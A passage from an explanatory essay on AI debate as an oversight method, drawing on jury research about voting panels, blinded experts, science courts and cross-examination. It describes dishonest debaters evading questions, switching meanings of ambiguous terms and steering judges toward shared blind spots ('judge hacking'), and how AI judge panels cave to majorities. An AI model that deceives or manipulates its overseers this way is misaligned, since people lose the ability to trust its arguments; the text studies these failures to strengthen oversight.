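For the speed limit, researchers could train one copy of a model to favour 20 miles per hour and another to favour 30. Each would debate a copy of itself in front of residents who had already said which limit they preferred. The question, the sides and the mix of judges would be the same in both sets of debates. If debaters are more persuasive when they believe their argument, the lower limit should win more often when the debaters favour it. Comparing residents who began with different preferences would show how much a judge's prior agreement affects the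 verdict. The training would have to change the model's opinion without teaching it better arguments for that opinion, which may be difficult.

Measuring the truth advantage also requires questions with checkable answers. The experiments by Rahman and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues (2026) included both judges who started out right and judges who started out wrong. Human judges became more accurate in both experiments, which would be hard to explain if they had just voted for what they already believed. Some of the AI judges instructed to hold a false belief became even less accurate.

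Neither experiment varied what the debaters believed. Claude Opus 4.5, which argued both sides in the 2026 experiment, probably knew many of the correct answers, so the correct side was usually also the side it believed. A full test would vary the truth, the debater's belief and the judge's belief independently, and include debaters who sincerely believe the wrong answer.

Moral questions with an obvious answer could be an intermediate step between factual questions and contested moral ones. Almost everyone thinks that a trial judge should refuse a bribe, so researchers could treat that as the correct answer and see whether debate helps the few who disagree. The speed limit question has no answer that is so widely accepted, but researchers could still repeat the debate with the speakers in the opposite order and ask the residents a month later whether they stand by their verdicts.

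## Panels of judges and changes of procedure

If a council puts the speed-limit debate to many residents instead of one, it has to decide how to combine their verdicts. Courts have long experience with group decisions, and have also tried to improve verdicts by changing how experts testify and which questions jurors must answer. Researchers have proposed similar changes to AI debate but have tested only a few.

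### When a majority is more reliable than its members

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a group vote is more accurate than one person's. Suppose five judges each pick the right one of two answers 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if at least three of them are, which has probability

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84.

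(The 10 and the 5 count the ways to choose which three or four judges are right.) With 25 such judges, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But voting lowers accuracy if judges are usually wrong. If each is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right 41% of the time with five judges and only about 16% of the time with 101.

The calculation also fails if judges make the same mistakes. Suppose each judge is right 90% of the time on three-quarters of questions but only 10% of the time on the rest, where they share a blind spot. Each judge is right 70% of the time overall, but a majority of five is right only about 75% of the time, and adding more judges cannot raise its accuracy above 75%. Debaters who practise judge hacking would try to steer debates towards the blind spot, which would make the majority even less accurate.

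### Panels that judged AI debates

Carro and colleagues tested panels in their 2026 experiment on little-known scientific and technological developments. They grouped people's individual verdicts and calculated how each group would have voted. They also had some people discuss the debate, either with each other or with two AI models.

| Human judges | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
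|---|---|---|---|
| Simple vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

(The first two rows show how often the group's vote was right, and the others how often individuals were.)

Weighted voting produced the highest accuracy, but the rise from 45.8% to 65.3% is mostly due to the debate, because those figures compare the groups' votes before and after reading it. Individuals in the same data were right about 61% of the time after the debate, so a simple vote added one or two percentage points and a weighted vote added about four. The percentages imply 72 groups of about three people, which is too few to measure such small gains. For comparison, Condorcet's calculation predicts 66% for three independent judges who are each right 61% of the time.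 It also explains why the simple vote did badly before the debate, when only about 47% of individuals were right.

Weighting votes by confidence makes sense if confident judges are right more often, as they were here, but the choice of weights matters. Suppose two judges choose the wrong answer and are 55% sure, while a third chooses the right answer and is 95% sure. The wrong answer wins a simple vote, and it still wins by 110 to 95 if each vote counts in proportion to the judge's confidence. If the judges are independent and their percentages are accurate, the best weight for a judge with confidence *p* is

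ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

which is 0.2 for each of the first two judges and 2.9 for the third. The right answer then wins easily. A judge who is 95% sure for no good reason would have just as much influence, though.

Discussion did not help when people talked to each other, and the small gain from talking to AI models could be due to chance. In the mock juries, by contrast, jurors with less formal education learned from the others. Carro and colleagues' groups of two to four people talked for three to ten minutes. None of them was an expert and they had all read the same short debate, so they may have had little to tell each other.

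Human judges may also contribute less as AI systems improve. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed earlier work in which simple oversight methods had seemed to succeed, and found that the human judges had probably helped because they knew things the models did not. That advantage shrinks as models become more capable.

### Panels of AI judges

Carro and colleagues also formed panels of three or seven AI judges. They told each judge to hold either a true or a false general belief about the subject, and gave the majority the true belief in half of the panels. If every judge had followed its assigned belief, the majority would have been right half the time.

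Some panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. The judges in diverse panels came from five models and played people with different backgrounds. Discussion raised the accuracy of judges in diverse panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels of seven copies, accuracy went from 50.9% to 48.1%, a change that could be due to chance. Diverse panels of three showed no clear advantage, and enlarging panels from three judges to seven did not significantly improve the final accuracy of any method.

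The source of the diverse panels' advantage is hard to identify, because they were already more accurate before the debate and their members differed in both the underlying model and the person they were playing. Carro and colleagues did not test voting by diverse panels, which might work better than discussion.

Discussion among copies went badly because some outnumbered judges gave in to the majority. In panels of three copies, 25% of judges who were outnumbered after the debate changed their answers during the discussion, compared with 8% of judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach agreement, 54% of outnumbered judges gave in, and the accuracy of the panels' decisions fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

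Outnumbered judges sometimes gave in to this pressure even when they were right. In panels of seven copies, outnumbered judges with the true belief abandoned it 16.5% of the time, while those with the false belief switched to the true one only 8.6% of the time. In diverse panels of seven, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, so the discussion moved outnumbered judges mostly towards the truth.

Research on juries also supports diversity, but it is more favourable to rules that require agreement. Hans describes two experiments by Bergold and Kovera in which members of diverse mock juries made more high-quality contributions to the discussion. Hans also argues that juries of twelve find facts better than juries of six, and that requiring a unanimous verdict makes jurors deliberate more thoroughly. A juror who disagrees can hold out for days and prevent a verdict, whereas the AI judges had three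 rounds to agree.

### Discussion that pushes awards upwards

Deliberation can also move a whole group in one direction. For *Deliberating about Dollars* (2000), Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade had more than 3,000 people eligible for jury service consider punitive damages in over 500 six-person mock juries. The juries tended to award more than their median juror had favoured before deliberating.

Sunstein and colleagues attribute the increase to a "rhetorical asymmetry", meaning that people find arguments for a higher award more persuasive than arguments for a lower one. Discussion also made the awards more erratic. When the juries instead rated how severe the punishment should be, discussion raised high ratings and lowered low ones, whereas it moved dollar awards mostly upwards.

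An asymmetry like this could remain in AI debate even if the debaters were equally skilled. If Alice argues that a company should pay $5 million and Bob argues for $1 million, a panel that discusses the debate might increase Alice's advantage rather than correct it. Taking the median of the figures judges give before they talk would avoid the effect of discussion, but not the effect of the debate itself.

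### What a majority means on a question of values

Condorcet's calculation assumes that one answer is correct. If 60 of 100 residents vote for the lower speed limit, what the council can conclude depends on what the votes are about.

Suppose first that they are voting on whether the lower limit would reduce injuries. If each resident is independently right 55% of the time, and the two answers seemed equally likely beforehand, a majority of 20 makes the odds

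(0.55 / 0.45)²⁰ ≈ 55 to 1

in favour of the majority's answer. This is strong evidence from people who are individually little better than a coin.

Now suppose the residents agree about the injuries and are voting on whether preventing them is worth the delay. Moral realists could treat the votes as evidence in the same way, but they would need a reason to think residents are right more often than wrong. Otherwise the vote mainly shows what residents want. Voting may still be a good way to decide, because the residents have to live with the result and each has an equal say.

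A panel meant to produce an accurate estimate should have knowledgeable judges with different blind spots, and may give confident ones more weight. If the goal is a fair decision, the panel should include the people affected and count them equally, since a resident who is certain that traffic matters more than safety isn't entitled to extra votes. Seven AI judges from different developers might improve an estimate, but they aren't affected by what happens to the street and have no obvious right to settle the disagreement.

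A fair vote can also become less fair when a developer uses it for training. If the same 60% of residents win on every question about roads, a system trained on majority verdicts will learn to side with them every time, even on questions that matter far more to the other 40%. Developers could instead train the system to describe the split or look for a compromise, such as a lower speed limit only near schools, but a debate with two assigned answers doesn't allow either.

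### Experts who do not work for one side

One of several ways courts have tried to reduce the bias of hired experts is to have the trial judge appoint an expert. Federal judges in the US may do this under Rule 706, but they seldom do. In a Federal Judicial Center survey published in 1993, only about a fifth of the judges who replied had ever appointed an expert. Those who had reported that the outcome nearly always agreed with the expert's opinion, which shows that such experts are influential but not that they were right.

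A neutral expert is most useful when specialists largely agree, because an expert chosen at random will then probably hold the majority view, whereas opposing experts make any field look divided. But if specialists are evenly split, a jury that hears only one appointed expert may not learn of the split, which is what it most needs to know when the evidence doesn't settle the question. The court could ask the expert to describe the range of opinion as well as give a personal view.

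Courts can also question opposing experts together, a practice that Australian courts developed and that is known as concurrent evidence or "hot-tubbing". The experts usually meet before the trial and list the points on which they agree and disagree. They then testify side by side, and can answer and question each other directly. Evaluations have mostly asked trial judges, lawyers and experts what they thought of the process, so they provide little evidence on whether it makes decisions more accurate. The practice is more common in cases without a jury. For jury trials, Hans passes on a more modest suggestion to schedule opposing experts one after the other, so that jurors needn't compare testimony they heard days or weeks apart.

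AI debates already put opposing arguments side by side, but they usually lack a list of agreed points. Such a list could save a judge from working out which claims are in dispute.

### Experts who do not know who hired them

A third reform lets the sides keep control over experts but hides from each expert which side is asking. In the method that the Civil Jury Project's *Blinded Experts* promotes to lawyers, a lawyer tells an intermediary what qualifications the expert needs and supplies the facts of the case. The intermediary finds an expert who is willing to testify for either side, and the expert writes a report without knowing which side requested it. The lawyer then decides whether to use the report.

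Robertson and Yokum (2012), in *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, showed 275 mock jurors a video of a staged malpractice trial with two medical experts. When neither expert was blinded, 46% of jurors found the doctor negligent. A blinded expert roughly doubled the odds of a verdict for the side that called them. Starting from 46%, doubling the odds would mean that about 63% of jurors found negligence with a blinded expert for the patient, and about 30% with one for the doctor.

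This measures how persuasive blinded experts are, not whether they make verdicts more accurate. The researchers designed the case to include negligent care, so a blinded expert for the doctor moved jurors away from the intended answer. In real trials, blinded experts might be right more often than hired ones, which would give jurors good reason to trust them. The experiment could not test this, because the researchers decided at random which expert to describe as blinded.

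*Mock Juror and Jury Assessment of Blinded Expert Witnesses* (2016) extended the research to jury deliberations. Jurors also found blinded experts more credible, but the other facts of the case and competing cultural values remained prominent in their discussions. In a simulated criminal trial, blinding helped the defence's expert but had no similar effect for the prosecution's.

Blinding also leaves lawyers free to discard reports they dislike, usually without the opponent finding out. The Civil Jury Project addresses this by allowing each side only one blinded expert per case and having the intermediary certify this. If 30% of qualified experts would support a claim, a lawyer limited to one expert has a 30% chance of getting a favourable report, but a lawyer who can try five has an 83% chance of getting at least one.

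Debaters in an AI debate have to know which side they are arguing. But an experimenter could ask a separate copy of the model for its opinion before assigning sides, and show the judge that opinion along with the debate. The copy would be under no pressure to argue for an assigned answer, though it would still share any bias the debaters had acquired in training.

### Teaching jurors and dividing the verdict

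B. Michael Dann, an Arizona trial judge, argued in 1993 that courts should treat jurors more like students and let them take notes, question witnesses and learn the relevant law at the start of the trial. Dann, Hans and others later tested several such changes with mock jurors who watched two experts disagree about DNA from hairs. Jurors understood the evidence better with a notebook containing the experts' slides and a glossary, or with a checklist to guide their decision. Taking notes and asking questions made no difference, perhaps because the trial lasted only an hour.

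Tutorials can help as well. According to Hans, a small study found that a Federal Judicial Center video about patents greatly increased viewers' knowledge, but some patent lawyers objected that the video favoured the patent office's point of view. A tutorial for debate judges would face the same difficulty, and on a value-laden question it might be impossible to write one that both sides considered neutral.

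Knowledge doesn't always reduce bias. Hans describes research in which people who knew more about science were more biased when they evaluated information about climate change. This is one reason to be cautious about special juries of educated people, which English and American courts once used regularly.

A simpler method is to tell judges what to ignore. In their 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues told the AI judge to "ignore persuasive language" and consider only whether the original answer was correct. Jurors often fail to disregard evidence when a trial judge tells them to, so developers should test the same AI judge with and without such an instruction before relying on it.

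Courts can also ask jurors separate questions, as California's negligence form does. Avani Mehta Sood surveyed people involved in US criminal justice, and most of them thought that specific questions would help jurors understand and apply the law. The survey doesn't show whether such questions lead to better verdicts. Hans describes a case about polluted groundwater in which the jury asked what one question meant and received a confusing answer. The jurors misinterpreted the question and gave inconsistent answers, and a court overturned their decision.

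Asking jurors separate questions doesn't guarantee that they will consider each one separately. Hans describes an experiment by Mark Alicke in which people read about a driver who caused an accident while speeding home to hide something. They blamed the driver more for the accident if he was hiding cocaine than if he was hiding an anniversary present for his parents. A juror who wants to punish the driver may answer every question with that result in mind.

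A panel's combined answers can conflict even when every member answers sincerely. Suppose three jurors in the pedestrian's case agree that the driver should pay only if the driver was negligent and the crash caused the back pain.

| | Was the driver negligent? | Did the crash cause the pain? | Should the driver pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First juror | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second juror | Yes | No | No |
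| Third juror | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The driver pays if the court counts votes on the separate questions, but not if it counts votes on the outcome. A debate panel that votes separately on facts and values would face the same choice, so its designers should decide how to count the votes before they see them.

### A court for facts only

In the most ambitious version of separate verdicts, different institutions decide the questions of fact and the questions of value. In 1967, the American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an institution, later called the science court, for scientific disputes that affect public policy. Advocates for each side would present evidence and challenge each other's claims before scientists with no stake in the dispute. These scientists would publish their conclusions about the facts but not recommend policy, leaving questions of value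 to politicians and voters.

Kantrowitz's judges would have been trained scientists, though less expert than the advocates on the issue, so they would have avoided some of the problems that jurors have with research methods. The proposal has had very little testing. A US presidential advisory task force recommended an experiment in 1976, and Minnesota's governor later proposed a science court on the health effects of a disputed high-voltage power line, but the hearing never took place.

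Critics objected that nobody can cleanly separate facts from values. For example, somebody would have to decide whether the court should consider the stress of living beside fast traffic as well as injuries. The court would also need a standard of proof. If the evidence makes it 86% likely that the lower speed limit prevents injuries, a court that demands 95% certainty will report the benefit as unproven, but a parent who fears injuries more than delays might consider 86% enough.

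The court could solve part of this problem by reporting a probability of 86% and letting the council decide whether that is high enough. Choosing which outcomes to study would still involve values, but the court could publish its reasons and consider outcomes that either side thought important. A science court seems most useful for disputes about a few well-defined facts and least useful for disputes mainly about which facts matter.

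Developers could divide questions for an AI system in a similar way, using debates to settle the factual parts and some accountable public process to decide how to weigh competing concerns, such as delay against injury.

### Cross-examining a copy of the debater

Some changes to debate have no close equivalent in court. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes experiments at OpenAI in which people debated difficult physics problems. The researchers wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes. Early debates in free text did not work reliably, even when intelligent, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters avoided questions, pretended to misunderstand and steered attention away from their weakest points.

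Making the debaters focus on one claim at a time revealed another problem: they could exploit ambiguous terms. In one debate, an iceberg containing a large air bubble floats in a full tub. The dishonest debater says that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and "its displacement increases", so water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, more ice does end up below the waterline, but that doesn't make the tub overflow. If it means the ice and the air together, a larger displacement would make the tub overflow, but the displacement doesn't increase. The debater can switch meanings depending on which step the opponent attacks.

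Barnes and colleagues' solution lets the honest debater question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy doesn't know which step the honest debater will attack, so it can't choose the more convenient meaning. If it says "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the claim that water spills over, and if it says "the ice and the air", the claim that the displacement increases. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the answers that a debater quotes.

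This is more like interviewing suspects in separate rooms than cross-examination in court, where the witness knows what has already come up. It is easy to do with AI systems but hard with people. One of the human versions used teams of two, and a debater's partner answered the question after seeing only the earlier part of the debate.

In theory, cross-examination lets a limited judge settle problems in NEXP, a larger class than PSPACE that includes some problems whose solutions are too long for the judge to read. The practical evidence is much weaker. Barnes and colleagues say cross-examination seems to help but do not report how much it improved accuracy. UK AISI notes that more recent experiments with human debaters, including the one by Michael and colleagues, did not use it. It has asked researchers to try to replicate the benefit.

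Cross-examination could be useful on value-laden questions because it checks consistency, which doesn't require an answer key. Suppose Bob argues that the lower speed limit is "unfair to drivers". He might mean that it delays them more than it helps anyone else, or that they had no say in the decision. Alice could ask an earlier copy of Bob which he meant, and then reply to that objection. But even honest people often use moral words vaguely. If Alice's copies give different accounts of what "fair" means, she may not have settled on a definition, so the judge should not automatically treat the inconsistency as evidence of dishonesty.

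### What the judge reports and what the debaters know

Judges who state probabilities can show whether they slightly prefer one side or are nearly certain, and Michael and colleagues' scoring rule gave their judges a reason to report those probabilities honestly. Carro and colleagues' results suggest that stated confidence contains useful information. However, neither experiment compared judges who gave probabilities with similar judges who could only pick a winner, so the effect of asking for probabilities is unknown. UK AISI lists as an open question whether weighting training signals by confidence would improve the resulting AI system.

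On a value question, the judge also needs to know what the probability refers to. A resident who assigns 70% to the lower speed limit could be 70% sure that it is morally right, expect to choose it 70% of the time after more thought, or have a moderately strong preference for it. Averaging these numbers across residents would mix answers to different questions. Asking residents how many hours of delay they would accept to prevent one injury would at least give the answers a common unit, although people struggle to choose such amounts consistently.

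Developers can also hide the judge's identity so that debaters can't adapt to the judge. This seems to affect which side debaters choose, since debaters in Carro and colleagues' 2025 experiment rarely abandoned their own belief when they had no description of the judge. In the 2026 experiment, human judges became more accurate even though the debaters did not know the judges' beliefs. No comparison group had debaters who did know, so whether secrecy improves accuracy remains untested.

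Hiding the judges' backgrounds from debaters becomes less effective during training, because debaters gradually learn from the verdicts what most judges like. If parents make up most of the panel, a debater can appeal to them without knowing anything about a particular resident. Secrecy also hinders the honest side, which can explain a confounded study better if it knows whether the judge has ever studied statistics.

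### Finding the judge's errors and allowing for them

Developers have to find human errors before they can design around them. *Models of Humans for Adjudicating AI Debate*, a project that planned to produce its first version by September 2026, gives the same kind of argument first to one side of a debate and then to the other. If the winner changes when the argument switches sides, the judges are responding to that kind of argument. This could work even when a question has no agreed answer. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about Elasky and colleagues' experiments, recommends that before using debate on new kinds of questions, developers check again that the critic recognises correct answers better than the judge does and that the judge doesn't just trust the critic.

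Other errors will remain hidden. A 2025 post from UK AISI, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a debate that is safe as long as these errors are rare. Alice tries to establish a claim, and Bob may replace the judge's answers on a small share of questions, say 2%. Alice wins only if her argument would succeed whichever answers Bob changed.

In the earlier example of 100 possible final claims, the judge always accepted one false claim that sounded like common sense. Under the new rule, Bob can overrule that answer, so Alice can no longer win by building her case on it. But Bob can just as easily overrule a correct answer. An honest Alice whose case depends on one crucial fact will lose even though her final claim is true, so she needs several independent ways to support it.

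The proposal also requires developers to decide which questions the 2% error limit applies to. People might stay within that limit on the questions they normally encounter but exceed it on those that trained debaters steer them towards. Measuring errors on the questions that debates reach would be safer, but people might not get 98% of those right, as the proposal assumes they do.

A reader of the post asked how anyone could check such an assumption without knowing the right answers. One reply was to have larger and more expert teams spend longer on some of the questions and see how often ordinary judges disagree with them. Another was to raise the allowance until the system stops doing useful work, then lower it a little. Nobody has tried the proposal with real judges. A slower, more expert team could plausibly reveal mistakes about what causes back pain, but on the ventilator or speed limit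 questions, the developers would first have to agree on whose moral judgement counts as more expert.
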